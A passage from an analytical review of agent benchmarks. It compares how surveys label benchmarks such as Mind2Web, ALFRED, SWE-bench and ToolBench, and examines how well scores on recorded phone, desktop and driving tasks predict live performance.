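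The open-loop and fully observable labels appear together especially often. PlanBench, TaskBench, Natural Plan (a set of scheduling and travel problems) and HumanEval (a set of short programming problems) all have both. Yet an open-loop task can be partially observable, like the three-cupboard search when the agent has to submit a fixed plan. Perhaps benchmark designers rarely set such tasks because an agent can fail them through bad luck. The coders may also have inferred one label from the other, because a task with a single written prompt looks fully observable when the agent will receive no further information. The tables don't contain enough information to distinguish these explanations.

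The pairing is weaker in the other direction, since not every closed-loop benchmark is partially observable. VIMA-Bench, in which a robot arm rearranges objects on a table, is marked closed-loop but fully observable. Such exceptions help when comparing benchmarks, because if every closed-loop benchmark were also partially observable, a low score could be due to either property. AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps, is partially observable and closed-loop, but unusually takes code as output.

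The 2026 tables show how lopsided the labels can be. The following counts cover four of the survey's eight domains.

| Domain | Environments | Offline | Completely observable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphical interfaces | 22 | 4 | 0 |
| Deep research | 24 | 6 | 0 |
| Embodied (robots and virtual characters) | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Games | 33 | 3 | 7 |
| Total | 97 | 15 | 9 |

Of these 97 environments, 76 are online and partially observable, six are online and fully observable, 12 are offline and partially observable, and three are offline and fully observable. In the first two domains, the observability label never varies, so it can't explain why an agent does better on one web benchmark than on another, or better on a phone than on a desktop.

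Environments labelled "partially observable" can hide very different things. *A platform-aware survey of execution, verification, and risk of graphical user interface agents* (2026) argues for treating web, mobile and desktop agents as separate regimes, partly because they differ in what the agent can observe and in how much depends on hidden state. A web page may hide a few lines that the agent can reach by scrolling, while a desktop may hide a background process or a file permission that scrolling won't reveal. A two-value observability label doesn't distinguish between these cases.

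### Recorded sessions in a closed loop

Mind2Web consists of stored snapshots of real websites and the actions people took on them. AndroidControl is similar but covers phone apps. Cao and colleagues label both benchmarks as non-interactive and closed-loop, which looks like a contradiction, because a closed loop seems to require an environment that responds to the agent.

Their formula for closed-loop planning allows the combination. It lets the agent choose action $a_i$ on the basis of all states so far, $s_{0:i}$, but it doesn't specify whose actions produced those states. In a live environment,

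$$s_{i+1} = T(s_i, a_i),$$

where $a_i$ is the agent's own action. In a recording,

$$s_{i+1} = T(s_i, a_i^*),$$

where $a_i^*$ is the action of the person who made it. The agent chooses its next action from the states so far in both cases, so both satisfy the formula. Adding the first equation as a condition would exclude recordings. The survey does include that condition in its general definition of a plan, but not in its definition of a closed loop.

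The omission matters when an agent is tested on a recording. If the recording shows someone finding the pan in the second cupboard, an agent that would have opened the first still sees the pan at the next step, because the recording continues regardless of the agent's choice. The agent can adapt to what it sees, so the protocol isn't open-loop in the sense of planning once and never looking again. But the agent can't learn that its own choice was wasted, and it doesn't have to find anything itself.

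The caption also leaves room for confusion, because it calls a loop closed when the task requires multiple interactions but does not specify whether "task" means the test or the underlying job. Buying a ticket on a website requires several interactions even if the agent's test includes none. The survey's description of phone benchmarks is ambiguous in the same way, since it calls the environment "typically static" but adds that reaching a goal often takes several interaction steps. The labels are consistent if "Env" describes the test and "Loop" describes the underlying job. A reader who takes both as descriptions of the test will misunderstand how it works.

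Li, Jin and colleagues separate the two properties, which helps only partly. They classify Mind2Web and AndroidControl as offline, so the two surveys agree that neither benchmark responds to the agent. But the 2026 survey defines the loop in two incompatible ways. A passage on training calls fixed data "open-loop" because a model learning from them never observes the consequences of its outputs, which would make Mind2Web open-loop. In the later list of attributes, an agent is open-loop if it receives only one initial observation and closed-loop if it receives a new one at each step and adapts. Mind2Web is closer to closed-loop under this second definition, although the agent can't correct its own deviations, an ability the survey lists among the benefits of a closed loop.

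Some of the survey's examples of open-loop and closed-loop environments describe agents instead. The survey gives HuggingGPT as an example of an "open-loop environment", but HuggingGPT is a system in which a language model plans calls to other AI models, and the survey describes its "global planning strategy". Under closed loops, the example of WebWalker describes how an agent explores websites and criticises its own progress. Listing these strategies as attributes of the environment can confuse readers, because they belong to the agent.

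An ambiguous definition therefore best explains how Mind2Web and AndroidControl are coded. The label "closed-loop" alone doesn't show that an agent can recover from its mistakes, so a reader has to check the interactivity label first.

### ALFRED

For ALFRED, by contrast, the surveys disagree about a fact. The May 2025 tables label it interactive, but the 2026 tables label it offline, on the grounds that it gives no live feedback and evaluates models by comparing their actions with "human-annotated ground truth".

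The metrics that Cao and colleagues list for ALFRED, task success and goal-condition success, support the earlier label. Task success is whether the household meets all the goal's conditions at the end of an attempt, and goal-condition success is the share of conditions it meets. If the task is to put a clean mug on the desk, someone has to run the agent's actions in the simulator to find out whether the mug is clean and where it is.

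The stated reason also misdescribes the demonstrations, which were produced by a planning program. People wrote the instructions. Elsewhere in the same survey, Li, Jin and colleagues praise ALFRED for household tasks with irreversible state changes, a feature that would matter little if the agent's actions did not change the environment.

The offline label is probably an error, because ALFRED's standard scores come from live attempts in a simulator. The mistake is understandable, since ALFRED also provides a large set of recorded demonstrations for training, and the word "dataset" covers both. "Offline" would be right for a next-action test built from those demonstrations. Anyone using the 2026 table to select recorded benchmarks would do better to leave ALFRED out, or at least to check which kind of score a paper reports.

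### What counts as hidden

In both SWE-bench and SWE-Gym, a model has to repair faults in software repositories, yet Cao and colleagues label SWE-bench fully observable and SWE-Gym partially observable. Their general explanation for code benchmarks is that each fragment of code "depends primarily on the current state of the program".

That describes the Markov property, which means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The states of a partially observable Markov decision process have this property too, so the explanation doesn't show that the agent can see the current state. An agent working on a large repository has usually read only some of the files, and the line that causes the fault may be in one it hasn't opened.

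A difference in protocol explains part of the discrepancy. In the original SWE-bench experiments, a model received the description of a fault and a selection of files, and wrote its correction in one answer. SWE-Gym came later and provides running copies of repositories in which an agent can open files and run tests, which changes the loop from open to closed. But a model that can't open further files sees less of the repository than an agent that can, so SWE-bench should be labelled partially observable as well. The full-observability label makes sense only if the "environment" is the text in the prompt, which is harder to defend now that agents commonly attempt SWE-bench by exploring the repository. The difference in observability labels seems to come from an unclear definition, and the change of protocol makes it look more reasonable than it is.

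Surveys also disagree about the observability of benchmarks for calling software tools. ToolBench gives agents access to a large collection of real web services. Cao and colleagues (2025) label it partially observable, while Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) label it fully observable. API-Bank tests tool calls during a conversation. Aghzal and colleagues label it partially observable, but the two later surveys label it fully observable.

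ToolBench is partially observable under the usual definition of state, which includes whatever affects what happens next. That covers the data behind the tools, most of which the agent doesn't see. An agent looking for a cheap flight can know exactly how to query a flight service without knowing what flights or fares exist. The agent would see the whole environment only if it were defined more narrowly, as the user's request, the tool descriptions and the replies received so far.

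The 2026 table doesn't apply the narrower boundary consistently. It marks the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard as partially observable, even though that benchmark also supplies descriptions of the functions an agent can call. Russell and Norvig's textbook offers a way to settle such cases. It counts an environment as effectively fully observable if the agent can detect everything relevant to its choice of action. A tool description is enough for a calculator but not for a flight search, because the agent can't choose a flight before seeing the results. One benchmark can contain both kinds of task, so even this rule may not give a single label for all of ToolBench.

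The line between unimodal and multimodal benchmarks is also unclear. Li, Jin and colleagues define a unimodal environment as one with a single kind of data, which can be pictures, but then describe the agent as working entirely through text. Their examples include MetaDrive, a driving simulator with visual input, and OSWorld-MCP, a desktop benchmark in which agents choose between graphical actions and tool calls. They call OSWorld-MCP unimodal because its tool calls use text, so the label appears to describe one of the agent's two ways of acting rather than what it sees. An agent that clicks on icons needs some view of the screen, and if it receives screenshots along with text, its observations are multimodal.

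### Several protocols under one name

The May 2025 tables list TravelPlanner, where the agent must plan an itinerary within a budget, as "both" for observability and for loop structure. Aghzal and colleagues' February 2025 survey marks it as partially observable. Neither survey is wrong, because TravelPlanner has one mode in which the agent gathers information with tools and another in which it receives the information in advance. The "partially observable" label fits the mode with tools.

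Listing "both" twice for TravelPlanner doesn't show which values belong together. Full observability goes with planning once, and partial observability goes with acting on search results. From the table alone, a reader might think that TravelPlanner also tests step-by-step planning with full observability. A separate row for each mode would avoid this.

Surveys also disagree about the observability of EmbodiedBench, a collection of simulated robot tasks. Its label is "both" in 2025 and "partially observable" in 2026, when Li, Jin and colleagues use it as an example of hidden state. Some of its tasks involve moving through rooms, where walls and furniture block the view. Others involve manipulating objects on a table, where one camera may show nearly everything that matters. "Both" is therefore the more informative label, but labelling each group of tasks separately would be better.

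A dataset can support protocols that aren't clear from its main description. In *m&m's*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested ten language models on tasks that combine several tools, such as one for processing images and another for text. They kept the queries and tools the same but varied whether a model wrote the whole plan at once or one step at a time, whether it wrote in Python or JSON (a structured data format), and which of three kinds of feedback it received. A single label for loop structure or output form would describe only some of these experiments, and a score would be hard to interpret without its settings.

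Access to tools can also change the interactivity label. The 2026 tables list Humanity's Last Exam, a fixed set of 2,500 difficult questions, as an online, partially observable environment. This makes sense if the agent may search the web, as agents in the survey's deep-research domain normally do. The tables list KOR-Bench, another set of written problems, as offline and completely observable. A model taking Humanity's Last Exam without web access would be in the same situation as one taking KOR-Bench.

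The survey also uses "offline" more broadly than it defines it. It defines an offline environment as one that relies on stored trajectories and compares the agent's actions with an expert's, but it applies the label to KOR-Bench, which has no trajectories to replay. In practice, the label covers anything that isn't live, much like "no" in the 2025 column for interactivity. PaperBench doesn't fit even this looser meaning, because its agents interact constantly with a computer as they write and run code to reproduce 20 research papers. Its "offline" label in the table is more likely a mistake than a sign of a different protocol.

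The table below brings the disputed cases together, with the most likely cause of each.

| Benchmark | May 2025 | Other coding | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mind2Web, AndroidControl | not interactive, closed-loop | offline (2026) | ambiguous definition of a loop |
| ALFRED | interactive | offline (2026) | error in 2026 |
| SWE-bench | fully observable | SWE-Gym partially observable (May 2025) | unclear definition of state, plus different protocols |
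| ToolBench | partially observable | completely observable (2026) | unclear boundary of the environment |
| API-Bank | fully observable | partially observable (February 2025) | unclear boundary of the environment |
| TravelPlanner | both | partially observable (February 2025) | two protocols |
| EmbodiedBench | both | partially observable (2026) | several kinds of task |

### How far the coding can be trusted

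When researchers sort material into categories by judgement, they often have two people do it independently and report how often the two agree. None of the three surveys gives such a figure where it defines and tabulates its labels. Without one, it's hard to know whether the disputed cases are exceptions or whether a second reader would have labelled many others differently.

Simple percentages of agreement would not be enough, because some labels are so common. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

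$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Among the 97 environments counted above, nine are completely observable and 88 partially. Two coders who assigned labels at random in those proportions would agree on about 83% of environments, since $(88/97)^2 + (9/97)^2 \approx 0.83$. If two real coders agreed on 90%, kappa would be only about 0.41, which most researchers would consider moderate at best. For the 46 environments in the first two domains, a coder could simply write "partially" every time and match the table perfectly.

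Comparing surveys is a poor substitute for a proper test of agreement, partly because the people who labelled the benchmarks weren't independent. Tianyi Men, Kang Liu and Jun Zhao co-wrote both the May 2025 survey and the 2026 one. Shared authorship would normally make agreement more likely, so the differences over ALFRED and ToolBench are notable. They may reflect a deliberate change of mind, but the later survey doesn't explain any such change in its discussion of these benchmarks.

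Labels can also conflict within a single survey. Cao and colleagues write that datasets for interior design provide interactive environments with both partial and full observability, but their table marks DStruct2Design, one of the two datasets they name, as fully observable and open-loop. The table seems more plausible, since DStruct2Design concerns floor plans in structured text. They also describe code benchmarks as interactive and suited to repeated debugging, which is true of SWE-Gym but not of HumanEval, where a model completes one short function from a prompt. The survey's general descriptions of each domain appear less reliable than the individual rows of its table.

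The surveys label other benchmarks consistently. Aghzal and colleagues and Cao and colleagues both treat PlanBench as fully observable, and BabyAI and TextWorld as partially observable. All three surveys label WebArena partially observable, and the two later ones label it live. Both surveys that discuss loops label TaskBench and TaskLAMA open-loop. Each of these benchmarks has one usual protocol, and there is little doubt about what belongs to its environment. PlanBench gives the agent a complete written description of a puzzle, while BabyAI hides whatever is outside the agent's field of view. The surveys disagree most about tool and code benchmarks, where the agent can often see the interface but not the data or files behind it.

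## Whether scores on recorded tasks predict success in live environments

The surveys agree that Mind2Web and AndroidControl replay recordings and that WebArena responds to the agent. This difference would matter less if an agent's score on recorded tasks predicted its success in a live environment. The score might predict the success rate itself, so that an agent that completes 30% of recorded tasks also completes about 30% of live ones. Or scores might differ from live success rates but still rank agents in the same order, which is enough to choose between two of them.

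An early comparison of recorded and live scores appears in *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded* (2024), in which Zheng, Gou and colleagues tested SeeAct, a web agent they built on OpenAI's GPT-4V. SeeAct completed more of the same Mind2Web tasks on the live websites than against the recordings. They attributed the difference largely to tasks that a user can do in several ways, of which the recording shows only one. The models in that study are now obsolete, but later studies have measured the same effect and tried to correct for it.

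### Several valid actions at each step

In *MobiBench*, Im, Jo and colleagues (2025) counted the valid actions at each step of 508 phone tasks in 66 apps and found an average of 2.95. Someone booking a flight, for example, might tap the search button, type a destination or open a page of suggested trips. The tasks came from four existing datasets, which supplied one route per task. Two language models proposed further actions for every screenshot, 27 people without specialist training corrected the proposals, and three people then voted on each step.

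An agent that chose each of these actions equally often would match an ordinary recording one time in three. Real agents match more often, presumably because they tend to prefer the same obvious actions as people.

MobiBench stores one recorded route per task, the default trajectory, but accepts any action from a list of valid ones (the "branches") attached to each step. Whichever valid action the agent chooses, the next screenshot comes from the default trajectory, and the software writes the default action into the agent's history. After an agent types a destination, its history may therefore show that it tapped the search button instead. This design keeps the dataset small. For the tasks taken from AndroidWorld, a live benchmark of 116 tasks in Android apps, annotators visited 991 pages, and Im and colleagues estimate that recording every valid route would have required visiting about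 6,533.

M3A, a simple phone agent running GPT-4.1, was scored in four ways on the same 105 AndroidWorld tasks to check the method. The scores are averages over three runs.

| Way of scoring | All 105 tasks | The 16 tasks with the most crowded screens |
|---|---|---|
| Live, human judges | 32.3% | 17.4% |
| Live, AndroidWorld's automatic checks | 30.6% | 14.6% |
| Recording with several valid actions | 34.0% | 47.9% |
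| Recording with one valid action | 16.2% | 29.2% |

Allowing only one valid action per step in the recording halved the agent's score, but allowing several brought it within two points of the score from human judges. Im and colleagues describe this as 94.72% agreement with human evaluators, but the figure compares two average scores, 34.0% and 32.3%, rather than verdicts on individual tasks. The averages could be this close even if the recording and the judges passed different tasks.

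The last column suggests that something like this happened. On the 16 tasks with the most crowded screens, the multi-branch score was 30 points too high. On the other 89 it was slightly too low, at about 31% against the judges' 35%, so the two errors partly cancelled. Im and colleagues attribute the high scores to people's tendency to record the shortest route. An agent that picks a valid but roundabout action is back on the short route at the next step, whereas in a live environment it would have to finish the longer one. Even the single-action score was too high on these 16 tasks. Recordings usually understate what an agent can do, but 16 tasks are too few to show how often they overstate it.

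Accepting only one action per step also narrows the gap between agents' scores. In their best configurations, GPT-4.1 and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini completed 42.7% and 32.7% of MobiBench tasks. When only one action per step counted as valid, they scored 27.4% and 23.0%. GPT-4.1 still led, but its lead shrank from 10 points to 4.4, a difference much easier to mistake for noise.

Whole-task scores on recordings are also very sensitive to a mistake that recurs in every task. GUI-Owl 7B, a small model trained to operate phones and computers, chose a valid action at 61% of MobiBench's steps but completed none of the tasks. When Im and colleagues excluded the steps that open the app and declare the task finished, it completed 36%. How much such a mistake would harm live performance depends on the mistake. An agent that can't use the command for opening an app might still find the icon and tap it,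 but one that doesn't recognise when it has finished may go on to undo its own work.

### Whose actions are in the history

In a recorded task, the history the agent sees at each step also contains the recorded person's actions rather than its own, usually without the reasoning the agent would have written. Two research groups have tried to make this history more realistic while keeping the stored screenshots. Both call the result semi-online, but their procedures differ.

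*UI-S1* (Lu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) keeps the agent's own actions and reasoning in the history until an action differs from the recorded one, which ends the attempt. The resulting semi-online score is the average of the share of each task that the agent got through and the share of tasks it finished. The paper tests how well this score predicts success in AndroidWorld using R², the share of the variation in live scores that a curve fitted to the recorded scores accounts for. It reports an R² of 0.934 for the semi-online score and 0.470 for ordinary step matching on AndroidControl.

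The first figure is probably too high. The paper's results table gives both the semi-online and the AndroidWorld score for 11 systems, and a straight line fitted to these 11 points has an R² of only about 0.57. The published figure was presumably calculated from fewer systems. The 11 systems are also not independent, since six of them are Qwen2.5-VL-7B with different prompts or training. Changing only the prompt moved Qwen2.5-VL-7B's live AndroidWorld score from 22.0% to 14.9%, while its semi-online score hardly changed.

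Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation*, test the agent on every step of every recorded task, even after a mismatch. If the agent's action matches the recorded one, its own action and reasoning enter the history. If not, the recorded step does. Compared with using only recorded steps as history, this raised the average step accuracy of all eight models they tested on five recorded datasets, by between 0.05 and 3.7 points. With only recorded steps in the history, Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct scored 59.4%, below Qwen2.5-VL-7B (60.0%) and Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct (60.4%). With its own matching steps included, it scored 63.1%, above both Qwen2.5-VL-7B (60.1%) and Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct (62.8%).

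Qu and colleagues also had live AndroidWorld scores for six models. Ordinary step matching had an R² of 0.48 with live success, and the semi-online version had 0.62. The semi-online version's advantage depends on the weakest of the six models. Without that model, the figures are 0.67 for ordinary matching and 0.65 for the semi-online version, so the comparison gives little reason to prefer either. Qu and colleagues describe their method as an approximation and "not as a substitute for full online evaluation".

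Both procedures add the agent's own actions to the history only when they are correct. Ross and colleagues' example of a predictor that has to work from its own earlier outputs showed that errors accumulate when the predictor's mistakes become part of its input. Semi-online scoring removes one artificial feature of recordings by making the history more familiar to the agent, but it still does not test the agent on a history that contains its own mistakes.

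### Which agent is better

Two agents with nearly the same score on recorded tasks can perform very differently in a live environment. Lu and colleagues report that AgentCPM-GUI-8B chose the recorded action at 69.2% of steps in AndroidControl, while their own model, UI-S1-7B, did so at 68.2%. In AndroidWorld, a live environment, AgentCPM-GUI-8B completed 16.4% of tasks and UI-S1-7B completed 34.0%. With 116 tasks, a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

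Yang and colleagues' theorem suggests that recorded tasks are more reliable for comparing versions of one agent than for comparing agents that behave differently. The training experiments in *UI-S1* provide a modest test of this. All five versions below start from the same model.

| Version | AndroidControl steps correct | AndroidWorld tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained base model | 52.7% | 14.9% |
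| Imitation of demonstrations | 56.1% | 21.7% |
| Reinforcement learning on recorded steps | 59.0% | 15.7% |
| Semi-online reinforcement learning | 66.8% | 30.4% |
| Imitation, then semi-online learning (UI-S1-7B) | 68.2% | 34.0% |

Recorded and live scores agree on the order of nine of the ten possible pairs. In the exception, reinforcement learning on recorded steps scored three points higher than imitation on the recording but six points lower live. The live gap is only about seven tasks, so the reversal may be chance. But this training rewards the model for exactly what the recording measures, and a recorded score could plausibly become less informative once someone has trained an agent to maximise it.

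For desktop computers, the best evidence comes from five systems that have scores on both AgentNetBench, which is recorded, and OSWorld, which is live. AgentNetBench, which Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *OPENCUA*, has 100 tasks, 61 on Windows and 39 on macOS. Like MobiBench, it accepts any of several actions as correct at each step. A click counts if it lands inside the right box, and typed text counts if it is close enough to the reference. The agent also has to declare the task finished at exactly the right step. OSWorld has 369 tasks, which agents carry out on a running computer.

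| System | AgentNetBench steps correct | OSWorld, limit of 15 steps | OSWorld, limit of 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 64.8% | 3.0% | 3.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 67.0% | 4.4% | 5.0% |
| OpenAI CUA | 73.1% | 26.0% | 31.4% |
| OpenCUA-7B | 75.2% | 24.3% | 26.6% |
| OpenCUA-32B | 79.1% | 29.7% | 34.8% |

Wang and colleagues report that live success within 15 steps follows a power law: it is proportional to recorded step accuracy raised to a fixed power, which is about 13 for these five systems. If errors were independent and each one ruined the task, success would also follow a power law, with the number of steps as the power. But the measured success rates are far from that prediction. With 13 steps, it gives OpenCUA-32B a success rate of about 5% ($0.791^{13}$), whereas the model completed 29.7% of tasks. Part of the difference may come from the tasks, since OSWorld runs on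 Ubuntu and the recordings show other operating systems. The rest suggests that agents can take some wrong steps in a live environment and still complete the task.

Five points also give little support for a curve, particularly when they fall into two clusters. The two general-purpose Qwen models complete under 5% of tasks and the three specialised agents complete 24% or more, so almost any rising curve would pass near both groups. Among the specialised agents, OpenCUA-7B scores higher than OpenAI CUA on the recorded tasks but lower on OSWorld. Wang and colleagues trained the OpenCUA models on other recordings from the same collection, with the same set of actions, and say this raises the models' recorded scores.

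A second possible reason is that the agents differ in how well they judge when to stop. OpenAI CUA declared the task finished at the right step in 80% of the recorded tasks, and OpenCUA-7B did so in 44%. Each task has only one such step, so it hardly affects the average over all steps, but in a live environment the agent has to get it right to complete any task.

How well recorded scores predict live success also depends on the live test's step limit. Wang and colleagues chose a limit of 15 steps for the comparison because a recording measures an agent's first choices, and a tight limit leaves few steps to correct them. Agents that perform similarly under a tight limit can differ more under a longer one. Claude 4 Sonnet and OpenCUA-32B completed 31.2% and 29.7% of tasks within 15 steps, but 43.9% and 34.1% within 50. No single recorded score can predict both results. Predicting success under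 a longer limit requires measuring something that a recording of correct steps leaves out.

### Recovery from mistakes

On a recording, a wrong action either ends the task or has no effect on what follows, so an agent never has to notice that it has opened the wrong screen and go back. In *UItron*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) give this as the reason agents in their tests scored higher live than on recordings. They recorded 109 tasks in popular Chinese phone apps, averaging five steps each, and ran 86 of the same tasks live, with GPT-4o judging success.

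Only one system, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, was the same model in both the recorded and live tests, because the live scores for UItron came from a version with additional training. UI-TARS-1.5-7B chose the recorded action at 77.4% of steps. If errors were independent, it would get all five steps right in about 28% of tasks, since $0.774^5 \approx 0.28$. It completed 29.3% of tasks in the recorded test, close to that estimate, and 38.9% in the live test.

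Recovery is a natural explanation for the extra ten points, but the comparison can't show how much of the gap it accounts for, because two other factors may contribute. The recording accepted only one route per task, so some of the gap may come from valid alternative routes. The sets of tasks also differ, because Zeng and colleagues left 23 tasks out of the live test due to problems such as failed logins. If the agent had failed all 23 on the recording, which is unlikely, its recorded success rate on the remaining 86 would have been about 37%, and the gap would nearly vanish.

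More recent agents show the same pattern on a larger scale. *ElderBench* (Zhan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine systems on 249 phone tasks collected from interviews with older adults in China, 130 of them live and the other 119 on recordings. All nine did better on the live tasks. Gemini-3-Flash, for example, completed 70.0% of the live tasks and 27.7% of the recorded ones, and GUI-Owl-1.5 completed 68.5% and 20.2%.

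The recordings in ElderBench are more flexible than those in MobiBench. Several people carried out each task, and software merged their routes into a graph whose nodes are screens and whose links are the actions people took. The agent can follow any path through the graph, including one that combines parts of two people's routes, but it fails if it does something that nobody demonstrated.

Zhan and colleagues suggest that live agents benefit from seeing updated screens and recovering by other routes, but warn that the live and recorded tasks differ. The recorded tasks come from five apps, for uses such as payments, ride-hailing and travel, which the researchers excluded from the live test because of privacy and unstable conditions. These tasks may be harder. The agents also rank differently in the two tests. Qwen3-VL-Plus came first live and fifth on the recordings, while UI-Venus-1.5 came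 first on the recordings and sixth live. The rank correlation over the nine systems is about 0.45, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

Im and colleagues propose recordings that contain occasional errors, so that an agent would sometimes be on a wrong screen and have to choose a way back. This would test whether an agent can repair someone else's mistake. It would not show whether the agent notices its own mistakes, because an agent that takes a wrong step has usually also written down a reason for it.

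### "Open-loop evaluation" in autonomous driving

Researchers in autonomous driving faced the same problem years before researchers working on language-model agents did. They record a person driving, give a planning program the stored sensor data and compare the path it proposes with the path the person took. This is called open-loop evaluation, because the proposed path doesn't affect the data the program receives next. In closed-loop evaluation, a simulator moves the car as the program directs.

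Planning researchers use the same words to describe how an agent decides, whereas driving researchers use them to describe whether the agent's decisions affect what happens next. A driving program that replans from fresh sensor data several times a second is therefore a closed-loop planner, but it can still undergo an open-loop evaluation. Driving researchers would call Mind2Web an open-loop test, although Cao and colleagues label it closed-loop, and both labels are correct within their fields. The terms "recorded" and "live" avoid this ambiguity.

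In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018), Codevilla, López and colleagues found that a driving model's error on recordings did not reliably indicate how well it drove in a simulator. Two models with the same error could drive very differently. Choosing better recordings and a better error measure improved the correlation considerably. MobiBench attempts something similar for phones.

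A program can score well on recorded drives without being able to drive safely. In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (2023), Zhai, Feng and colleagues built a small neural network that received only the car's own recent path, speed and similar measurements, with no camera images or other information about its surroundings. On nuScenes, a widely used set of recorded drives, its proposed paths were on average closer to the human driver's than those of planners that used cameras, although the camera-based planners did better on predicted collisions. A car's speed and direction largely determine where it will be a few seconds later, so a program can score well by continuing the current motion, even though a car driven this way would not avoid obstacles.

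Dauner and colleagues found a similar conflict in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023), using nuPlan, a benchmark with both kinds of test. The planner with the best recorded scores ignored other vehicles and used no information about the scene except the centre line of its lane. When planners controlled the simulated car, simple hand-written rules did better than many learned planners. Dauner and colleagues concluded that predicting the recorded path and driving well are different tasks that researchers should treat separately.

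Phone and computer recordings may contain similar shortcuts. For instance, people nearly always press enter after typing a search term, and an agent could learn this without using the screenshots. Researchers could measure the effect by scoring an agent that receives the goal and the history but no screenshots. If it did almost as well as an agent with screenshots, the recorded score would be weak evidence that an agent can use what is on the screen.

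### Few agents and different tasks

The evidence on phones and computers is limited because the studies that ran the same tasks in both recorded and live environments tested only one agent, while the studies that tested more agents used different tasks in each.

| Study | Systems with both scores | Same tasks in both tests | Relation found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Im and colleagues | 1 | yes | half the live score with one valid action, close to it with several |
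| Zeng and colleagues | 1 | mostly | 29.3% recorded, 38.9% live |
| Wang and colleagues | 5 | no | nine of ten pairs in the same order |
| Qu and colleagues | 6 | no | R² of 0.48, or 0.62 semi-online |
| Zhan and colleagues | 9 | no | rank correlation of about 0.45 |
| Lu and colleagues | 11 | no | R² of about 0.57, semi-online |

Testing one agent on both recorded and live tasks can show that the recorded score understates live success, but not whether recorded scores rank agents in the same order as live scores. Testing several agents gives some evidence about ranking even when the recorded and live tasks differ, but the gap between the two scores then means little because one set of tasks may be harder.

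Samples this small also leave wide margins of error. An R² of 0.48 implies a correlation of 0.69, if it is treated as the square of an ordinary correlation. With six models, the 95% confidence interval for that correlation runs from about −0.3 to 0.96. The interval for the semi-online version's correlation of 0.79 runs from about −0.1 to 0.98. Both intervals include zero, and they overlap almost completely. Even these intervals assume that the six models are independent, which is doubtful when developers build many agents on the same few base models.

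Noise in the live scores also weakens the correlations. If an agent completes 30% of AndroidWorld's 116 tasks, its score has a standard error of about four percentage points, so a second set of equally difficult tasks could easily change its rank among agents with similar scores. Some disagreement between recorded and live rankings would therefore remain even if the recordings were perfect.

Scores on recorded tasks predict some live comparisons better than others. Large differences, like the one between the Qwen models and the specialised agents on AgentNetBench, appear in both recorded and live tests. So do most differences between versions of one model, unless one version was trained specifically to match recordings. When agents from different developers score within a few points of each other on recorded tasks, their order is weak evidence of their order in live environments. In the one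 comparison that used a single agent, identical tasks and human judges, the recorded success rate was about half the live rate. Nobody knows how stable that ratio is, so a recorded success rate should not be treated as an estimate of the live one.

### What recordings gain in cost and repeatability

Researchers still use recordings because live tests are expensive to build. Someone who knows the app in detail has to write code for each task to check whether the agent succeeded. Im and colleagues counted 17,458 lines of such code for AndroidWorld's 116 tasks, or about 150 per task. They argue that this expense leads developers of live benchmarks to favour simple open-source apps, and AndroidWorld's screens do have fewer elements than those in the other datasets they used. Recording a task requires only someone who can do it. Wang and colleagues collected more than 22,000 recorded desktop tasks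 for about $20,000, roughly a dollar each, although turning 100 of them into a benchmark took further manual work.

Recorded tests also run faster. In the MobiBench comparison, the live test took about five times as long as the recorded ones because the agent had to wait for real apps to respond. Recorded tests score every step and so show which kinds of action go wrong, whereas a live test of 100 tasks produces only 100 results, each a success or a failure.

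Stored screenshots are the same on every run, but a live environment varies even when the tasks stay the same. Wang and colleagues ran one of their agents 16 times in OSWorld with the randomness in the model's choices switched off. The starting conditions differed only in details such as the system date. With a limit of 50 steps, the agent completed 20.1% of tasks in a single run, but 38.6% at least once in 16 runs. It therefore solved many tasks in some runs and not in others, for reasons unrelated to its ability. Differences in network speed and occasional CAPTCHAs added to the variation. Live websites also change over months, so scores from a year apart may not be comparable.

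The 16 runs show that small changes in the environment can determine whether an agent succeeds, and people who use the agent will meet such changes every day. A recording gives the same score each time partly because it leaves these changes out, which is a drawback of its stability. Repeated live runs can measure how much the changes matter, but they make live testing even more expensive.

For some tasks, a recording is the only reasonable choice unless researchers build a copy of the app in which the money isn't real. Few researchers would let an untested agent repeatedly make real payments or order real taxis, and Zhan and colleagues used recordings for payment and taxi apps. Building a copy would take an amount of work closer to what AndroidWorld required.

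## Experiments that hide or reveal part of the environment

Researchers can measure how much observability affects a score by giving an agent the same tasks twice, once with part of the state hidden and once with all of it shown. A lower score when part of the state is hidden can have several causes. In the text kitchen, an agent searching for the pan has to choose which cupboard to open next and remember which ones were empty. It may have to infer something it hasn't seen, for instance that someone moved the pan, because the stove where it stood is now bare. It also has to decide when it knows enough to stop looking. A partially observable benchmark can test all four abilities (search, memory, inference and acting under uncertainty), but the harness often handles part of this for the agent.

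### Searching for objects in a shared house

PARTNR is a benchmark of household tasks, such as carrying plates from a dining table to the kitchen, for a robot and a simulated human. In *Observe, Share, or Predict?*, Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues (2026) ran 1,000 of these tasks with a separate language-model planner for each agent. The houses have, on average, about 12 rooms, 56 pieces of furniture and five objects. Both agents know the rooms and furniture from the start. In the partially observable condition, they have to find the objects, and each agent's software records only what comes into that agent's view. In the fully observable condition, both agents always know the position and state of every object.

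The clearest comparison used Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from 2024. In the partially observable condition, the two agents shared what they knew about objects whenever they were in the same room. They completed 76.9% of tasks, the same share as with full observability. But an average attempt took 3,041 simulator steps when objects were hidden and 1,742 when they were not, or 43% fewer. Comparing only success rates would miss what appears to be a large effect of observability.

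The pattern is similar when the agents don't pool their knowledge. In some runs, each agent could also see what its partner was doing, though in the partially observable condition it could do so only when both were in the same room.

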